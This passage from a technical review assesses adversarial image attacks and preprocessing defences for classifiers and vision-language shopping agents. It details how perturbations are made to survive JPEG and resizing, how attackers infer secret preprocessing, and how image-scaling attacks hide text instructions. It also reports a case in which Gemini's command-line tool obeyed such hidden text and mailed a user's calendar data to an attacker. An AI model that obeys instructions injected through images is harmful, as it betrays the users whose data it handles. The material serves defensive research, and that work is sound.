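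Finally, the tester should save the attacked image in a lossless format with whole-number pixel values, reload it, compare the reloaded copy with the original and classify that copy. At a budget of 8/255, no value may differ by more than 8. This check would have exposed the mistake in the first attack on the multi-resolution ensemble. It can also expose attacks whose changes are too small to survive storage. DeepFool's perturbations of AlexNet, for example, changed a typical value by a sixth of a level, and rounding removes any change smaller than half a level. Xu and colleagues converted their attacked images to 8-bit pixel values before testing.

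### Unsettled cases in 2025 and 2026

The results for plain resizing, blur and JPEG compression on classifiers are fairly clear, and Borji's test gives no reason to doubt them. Defences that rebuild the image with a random generative model, such as IRAD combined with a diffusion model, are harder to judge.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) tested EOT on such systems by comparing its gradient with the ideal one, computed for the exact random choices the defence would make in the test. The average correlation was only 0.17. Perturbations computed for two different sets of random choices had a correlation of 0.08. The researchers conclude that EOT here is more like an attack transferred from one model to another than an accurate estimate of the gradient.

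A correlation of 0.17 is still useful to an attacker, since two random directions among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a correlation of about 0.02. For small perturbations limited by Euclidean norm, a step that has a correlation of 0.17 with the best direction raises the loss 17% as much as an equally large step in the best direction. The attacker would need a perturbation roughly six times as large for the same effect, which can easily decide whether the attack succeeds under a fixed limit.

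Whether this counts as robustness depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. An attacker cannot know the system's random choices in advance, and so cannot compute the ideal gradient, which gives real protection against a single attempt. But the defence makes new choices on each run. If a perturbed image fools it on one run in ten, an attacker who submits the image 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). An operator can reduce this risk by averaging many runs for every image, but this takes considerably more computing time and again produces a fixed classifier whose gradient an attacker can estimate.

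## Resizing in deployed vision-language systems

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many now run agents that use screenshots to decide what to click or buy. Other software has usually altered a picture before the model receives it. A web shop may shrink and compress a seller's photo, a browser then scales it to fit the page, and the model's own image processor may resize the screenshot again. Each step discards some fine detail, so it acts as a filter even though it was not intended as a defence.

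Leaving out resizing and cropping can make attacks look stronger in the laboratory than they are in use. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that researchers who computed perturbations on one classifier and tried them on another often fed the attacked images straight into the second. The attacks did worse when each target classifier's usual resizing and cropping were restored, although the attackers had not planned for these steps.

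### JPEG compression in front of a shopping agent

Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, simulated a web shop page with five products in a row. The attacker is a seller who controls one product photo, which takes up 6.7% of the page, and may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The seller does not know where in the row the photo will appear or which products will be beside it.

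Their attack, PRAC, targets the model's attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the output. Across the four models they tested, the perturbation raised the photo's average share of attention from 6.4% to 21.2%. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B chose the seller's product 19.5% of the time with the unaltered photo, which is about chance, and 93.3% of the time with the attacked one. Seip and Hein then applied simple transformations that the attack had not accounted for.

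| Transformation | Seller's product chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 93.3 |
| Darkening by 15 levels | 89.3 |
| Weak 3 × 3 blur | 58.1 |
| Stronger 3 × 3 blur | 25.1 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 26.3 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 21.6 |
| Random noise, typically 8 levels | 20.6 |

Darkening the image changed every pixel value by nearly twice the attacker's budget but preserved fine detail, and it hardly weakened the attack. Blur and JPEG compression, which remove fine detail, brought the seller's success close to chance. Adding noise had the same effect without removing anything, so removing fine detail was not the only way to disrupt the perturbation.

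Seip and Hein next optimised the perturbation through a smooth approximation of JPEG, then tested it with real JPEG compression. The figures show how often each model chose the seller's product.

| Model | Unaltered photo (%) | Attack, no JPEG (%) | Attack, then JPEG (%) | Attack optimised through JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5 | 93.3 | 21.6 | 53.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9 | 82.5 | 22.2 | 32.4 |
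| Kimi-VL | 20.2 | 97.7 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| EvoCUA | 21.6 | 75.4 | 27.5 | 45.1 |

On Qwen3-VL, the informed attacker regained 31.7 of the 71.7 points that JPEG had removed, or 44%. On GLM-4.6V, the attacker regained 17%. JPEG held up better here than it did when defending classifiers, where an attack by Räber and colleagues left 0.24% accuracy. One likely reason is that this perturbation has to work in five positions and beside unknown products, which leaves less room to counter compression. The experiment was also a brief demonstration, so a more thorough attack might regain more.

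The models' own resizing did not protect them, because Seip and Hein rewrote the image processors so that they could compute gradients through them. Anyone can do the same when a model's code and weights are public.

### Perturbations built to survive a web page

The agent in the study by Lin and colleagues also runs on Qwen3-VL-8B. It sees a 960 × 540 pixel page with five product photos, each 176 × 176 pixels, and has to pick the product named in the search box. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The perturbation budget is 64/255, eight times the standard one, so the changes are visible. But two people who sorted the photos by product did at least as well on the perturbed photos as on the clean ones.

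Lin and colleagues made two kinds of perturbation on the undefended model. One kind used only low frequencies. They optimised the other to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, much as expectation over transformation (EOT) does. They then imitated how a website processes photos by shrinking each attacked photo to half size, compressing it at JPEG quality 75 and enlarging it again.

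| Perturbation | Pages where the attack worked, photo as made | Pages where it worked after halving, JPEG and enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency | 41 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Optimised to survive web processing | 37 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

The low-frequency result is surprising because shrinking and compression mostly spare coarse patterns. It suggests that a perturbation can lose its effect while keeping most of its energy. Another measurement in the study supports this: a purifier stopped most of the attacks but left a median of 91% of the low-frequency perturbations' energy in the photo. Coarseness alone therefore did not get these attacks past the processing, whereas attacks prepared for the processing did get past it and lost only six pages.

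#### Defences compared at equal cost

Without a defence, at least one of the perturbations steered the agent to the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so the agent's accuracy was at most 28.3%. Lin and colleagues compared several defences. To make the comparison fair, they matched the settings so that a simple transformation reduced clean accuracy by no more than the purifier it was compared with.

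The main purifier, DC-4, is a shortened version of the existing Divide-and-Conquer method. It adds random noise to the page, then removes the noise with a diffusion model in four steps. It works on overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, so the page keeps its full resolution. The adaptive attacker optimised the perturbation for the specific page by optimising through the defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy, unaware attacker (%) | Robust accuracy, adaptive attacker (%) |
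|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise, typically 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG compression at quality 60 added about 12 points of accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it, but an adaptive attacker removed nearly all of that protection. Much heavier compression, at quality 10, kept 68.3% accuracy against the unaware attacker's perturbations, which were built to survive web processing, but lost 7.5 points on clean pages. Accuracy depended on how the attacker prepared. On the same pages, compression and blur kept 95.0 to 96.7% accuracy against PRAC at 8/255, but only 28.3 to 31.7% against the perturbations built for web processing.

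The simple defences compared were JPEG compression, fewer intensity levels and added noise. Plain downscaling was not tested, but two results come close. The prepared attacks still worked on 31 pages after the halving step, though that step was combined with compression. Lin and colleagues also shrank the whole page to 256 × 256 pixels before running DC-4. Compared with full resolution, robust accuracy against the unaware attacker fell from 87.5% to 79.2%, and the loss on clean pages rose from 3.0 to 16.5 points. Shrinking therefore did not improve this purifier, though on its own it might still do better than JPEG.

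#### How firm the purifier's figures are

The 57.5% is an upper bound, and with 60 pages its 95% interval runs from 45 to 70%. When Lin and colleagues tripled the number of attack steps and added a restart on 20 pages, the accuracy of a simpler purifier fell from 95 to 80%, so the original attack had not converged. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5 to 95%. These figures are higher than in the main test, which counted the worst of several perturbations.

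In a check on ten pages, DC-4's accuracy was 70% at budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255, and 30% at 128/255. The lack of an early decline is a possible sign of gradient masking, although the five-point rise is equivalent to only half a page. EOT also estimates gradients poorly for purifiers that make random choices. A better attack could well lower the 57.5%, and perhaps the 80.8% too.

On a shop page, one run of the diffusion purifier DC-4 took 1.05 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPU, compared with 45.57 seconds for the method's original 200-step version. The agent's decision combined four runs, so a page would take about four seconds if they ran one after another, which is slow but usable for shopping. Seip and Hein had expected diffusion purifiers to be too slow for an agent that acts step by step.

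### What resizing costs when the agent has to read

Lin and colleagues also asked the model about text in photographs, such as signs and labels. The purifier lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points at full resolution and by 35.7 points after a resize to 256 × 256 pixels. On 1,000 other questions, the losses were 5.9 and 41.5 points. With the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the loss from resizing and purifying was 58.8 points.

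The comparison slightly favours full resolution, because the agent took a vote over 20 runs at full resolution and only 8 at low resolution. It used votes because the purifier adds random noise, so its results differ on each run. When the agent instead averaged the scores of four full-resolution runs, the loss was 10.8 points, still 25 points less than with the resize. The full-resolution vote takes 28 seconds per photograph, at 1.41 seconds per run.

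The 35.7 points may reflect the purifier's noise as well as resizing, because the noise could damage small letters more than large ones. Even without a purifier, Qwen2-VL, a still older model in the same family, lost half its score on a reading test when Liao and colleagues shrank the images by a factor of 4.

Resizing a shop page from 960 × 540 pixels to 256 × 256 shrinks it by a factor of 3.75 horizontally and 2.1 vertically. A letter 12 pixels tall and 8 wide becomes less than 6 pixels tall and about 2 wide. An H needs at least three columns of pixels, two for its uprights and one for the gap between them, so it cannot be drawn at that width. A product photo shrinks to about 47 × 83 pixels, which is usually enough to recognise a shoe or a lamp. This difference probably explains why resizing lowered scores by 16.5 points on shop pages and by more than twice as much on questions about text.

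#### The model reads the same pixels that the attacker changes

Lin and colleagues found that filtering only the parts of an image that do not matter would leave the attack intact, though it might avoid this drawback. When they blanked the photo of the product the agent was looking for, the agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, about the level of guessing, but it stayed at 93.5% when they blanked the photo of another product.

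In photographs with text, an attack at 8/255 that changed only the letters and their edges succeeded on 25 of 50 images. An equally long attack on areas of the same size elsewhere succeeded on 1 of 21. Purifying only the five product photos lowered clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything except the photos lowered it by 0.8 points. A filter that leaves the letters sharp does not protect the area where attacks are most likely to succeed.

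### How far secret preprocessing helps

Operators of commercial systems need not publish how they resize and compress images. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how well this secrecy protects against attackers who can submit images to a classifier but see only the label it returns. These attackers make many small changes to an image and check whether the label changes. An unknown resizing step wastes many of these attempts because different large images can shrink to the same small one.

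The classifier was a ResNet-18 that took images 224 pixels a side, and the attacker submitted images 1,024 pixels a side. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbations a strong attack needed to produce any wrong label. An informed attacker computed the perturbation at the small size, then found the shortest change to the large image that would produce it after downscaling.

| Resize | Attacker does not know it | Attacker knows it |
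|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |

Bilinear scaling made the perturbation about seven times as long for an attacker who did not know about it. Most of that came from secrecy, since knowledge of the resize cut the length from 25.5 to 6.0. The remaining factor of 1.67 is close to what the geometry of the resize predicts. Suppose each new pixel falls a fraction t of the way between two source pixels in one direction. Their weights are then 1 − t and t, and the squared length of the cheapest change grows by a factor of 1/(t² + (1 − t)²). If all values of t are equally common, the average is

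∫₀¹ dt / (t² + (1 − t)²) = π/2.

The same factor applies in the other direction, so the length grows by π/2, or about 1.57. In the seven attacks that Sitawarin and colleagues ran through this resize, the measured factor was between 1.55 and 1.67. For nearest-neighbour scaling, the predicted factor is 1, and the measured factor for the strong attack in the table was 1.03.

JPEG compression at quality 60 did even less against an informed attacker. The average perturbation needed had a length of 9.2 when the attacker did not know about the compression, but only 1.5 when the attacker did, compared with 3.6 without compression. Rounding may explain this, because it can enlarge a tiny change by pushing a value to the next rounding level.

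#### Finding out what the system does

An attacker can discover the preprocessing by guessing and testing. Sitawarin and colleagues started with two nearly identical images on either side of a class boundary, where almost any change alters a label. They then modified both images in a way that the guessed resize would cancel. If the labels stayed the same, the guess was probably right.

On classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, identifying a commonly used resize took 49 attempts on average, and identifying a JPEG quality setting took 70. Identifying a resize took 632 when the output size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. One of the attacks kept improving for about 10,000 attempts, so even the longest search adds only about 6%, and the attacker has to do it only once per system. Hugging Face also publishes the preprocessing details of most of its models, which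 makes the search unnecessary for those models.

Combining several preprocessing steps gave more protection and made secrecy matter less. When a system resized, cropped and then JPEG-compressed images, an attacker who did not know the steps needed an average perturbation length of 283.1 to produce a particular wrong label, while an informed attacker needed 153.7. Secrecy thus multiplied the length by about 1.8, compared with 3 for bilinear scaling alone. Without preprocessing, the same attack needed only 19.1. This is evidence of protection against attackers who see only labels, but an attacker with gradients might need a much smaller perturbation.

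Agents should be harder to probe than classifiers. Probing depends on noticing when a label flips between two nearly identical images, but an agent's answers can vary between runs on the same image. The attacker would therefore have to repeat each attempt, and each one may involve a whole web page. No experiment with an agent has measured how much extra work this requires.

An attacker who doesn't know the exact settings can also prepare for a wide range of likely ones. Lin and colleagues tested JPEG compression at quality 20 on questions about text, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities between 60 and 95, and fell to 57.1% when the attacker added one perturbation prepared for qualities between 10 and 95.

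### How a resize can show the model a different picture

Resizing can itself make an attack possible. When nearest-neighbour scaling shrinks each side of an image by a factor of k, it reads only 1/k² of the pixels. Shrinking an image from 896 to 224 pixels a side (k = 4) uses 50,176 of its 802,816 pixels. The rest have no effect on what the model receives, but they make up nearly everything a person sees, so someone who controls the sampled pixels can make the small image show something else. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) defines such an attack as a minimal change that leaves the full-size image looking the same but turns it into a chosen target when it is downscaled.

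The share of pixels used in downscaling falls quickly as images grow. When each side shrinks by a factor of k = 10, nearest-neighbour scaling uses 1% of the pixels and bilinear scaling with a fixed window uses 4%. An attacker can therefore hide changes more easily in a large phone photograph than in a small one.

This attack differs from an adversarial perturbation in two ways. First, the attacker changes a few pixels by as much as necessary, so a limit of 8 levels per value would rule the attack out. Second, the model correctly classifies the image it receives, so training a more robust classifier does not help.

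In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Andrew Lohn credits Qixue Xiao and colleagues with discovering the downscaling attack in 2017. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues compared the window widths in three imaging libraries, explained why narrow windows make the attack possible, and proposed a defence designed for it. Lohn's example is a photograph of a sloth that becomes a shark when downscaled to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3. At that size, the scaler reads only 1.4% of the photograph's 25 million pixels.

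### Anti-aliasing as a remedy

Lohn tested anti-aliasing, which widens the scaler's window, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs resized to 2,000 pixels a side. Each had another photograph hidden in it for the classifier Inception-v3. Lohn scaled the images with the machine-learning library TensorFlow, first with its default settings and then with anti-aliasing. The figures are the percentages of images for which the classifier's top prediction matched the visible or the hidden photograph.

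| Images and scaling | Inception-v3, visible picture | Inception-v3, hidden picture | VGG-16, visible picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, default | 86.9 | 0.2 | 71.3 |
| Attacked, default | 0.2 | 86.6 | 34.3 |
| Clean, anti-aliasing | 85.0 | 0.2 | 69.0 |
| Attacked, anti-aliasing | 82.1 | 0.3 | 67.7 |

With the default settings, Inception-v3 classified the hidden picture as reliably as it normally classifies a visible one. Anti-aliasing reduced its accuracy on the hidden picture to chance. The altered pixels make up about 9% of the large image, so in a plain average the hidden picture contributes about a tenth of each new pixel. This is too little for the hidden picture to be recognised, but enough to blur the visible one slightly.

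VGG-16, another classifier, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and never recognised the hidden pictures. The attack reveals them only at the size it was made for. It still halved VGG-16's accuracy on the visible pictures, because scattered pixels of the hidden ones remained after resizing.

Anti-aliasing reduced accuracy on clean images by about 2 points, which Lohn attributes to blurring. It can also make resizing large images orders of magnitude slower. These drawbacks are modest for most uses but may matter for a service that handles millions of uploads. TensorFlow and OpenCV both left anti-aliasing off by default in 2020.

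Anti-aliasing stops attacks that make an image turn into a different one when it is downscaled, but it does not stop ordinary adversarial perturbations. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) studied attackers who exploit the scaler and the classifier together but can see only the classifier's outputs, and found that most scaling defences were ineffective against them.

### Hidden instructions in production systems

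With a vision-language model, the hidden picture can contain text that the model may treat as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security company Trail of Bits showed that this worked on systems in everyday use: Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's agent.

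In the demonstration with the command-line tool, a user uploaded an image that looked harmless. When the tool shrank the image, text appeared instructing the model to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's e-mail address. The model did so through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The tool did not ask for confirmation, because the default configuration for Zapier approved every action automatically.

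The command-line tool showed no preview, so the user could not see the image the model received. Vertex AI Studio did display the image, but at its original resolution rather than the resolution the model received. Trail of Bits also had to work out which scaling method each system used. It did this from the outside with test images, so keeping the method secret did not protect these systems.

The company gives no success rates. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) reports that an attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash that adjusted the image in response to the model's answers succeeded 84.5% of the time across various scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for attacks that did not.

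Trail of Bits recommends that operators limit the size of uploads and avoid shrinking images. If a system must shrink them, it should show the user exactly what the model receives. The company considers it more important that text in an image can never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit consent. Requiring consent protects against malicious instructions however they reach the model, including ones visible in a picture the user never looked at closely.

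#### Text that appears through averaging

Trail of Bits advises against relying on a safer scaling method, while Lohn concluded that anti-aliasing eliminates the threat, at least in the form he studied. A later experiment by Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), reported in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, supports Trail of Bits' more cautious view. They generated pictures of textures such as foliage and woven cloth with text worked into them, then shrank the pictures from 512 to 64 pixels a side with Lanczos resampling. This method normally averages over a wide window, so skipped pixels probably do not explain the semantic shift.

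An attacker can hide text in an image's coarse structure by covering it with fine texture. Suppose the letters are 10 levels darker than their surroundings and the texture varies at random by about 40 levels from pixel to pixel. At full size, the texture is four times as strong as the letters and hides them. Averaging each 8 × 8 block of pixels (k = 8) reduces the texture to about 5 levels but leaves broad letters at 10. The text therefore becomes visible under the same averaging that suppresses adversarial perturbations.

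Zhao and colleagues counted a success when a model reported the hidden text from the small version but not from the original. The average success rate over four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, depended strongly on the size.

| Side after shrinking (pixels) | k | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 58.75 |
| 128 | 4 | 17.68 |
| 224 | 2.3 | 6.85 |
| 336 | 1.5 | 5.60 |

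Few deployed systems shrink a picture to 64 pixels, so the practical danger is limited. When the researchers placed the pictures on web pages, the agents detected hidden instructions more often but acted on them only about 4% of the time. The test did not involve human viewers, so a person might see text that the models did not detect at full size.

General-purpose input transformations gave little protection. ScaleGuard, a detector that checks whether an image's content stays consistent across sizes, lowered the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% against attackers who did not adapt to it, and rejected none of the matched clean images. Against attackers who did adapt, it lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, but they had only one round to do so. Checking content this way should suit screenshots better than comparing class labels. Shrinking an image makes ordinary lettering unreadable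 but reveals hidden text, so a detector that looks only for text appearing at small sizes should raise few false alarms.
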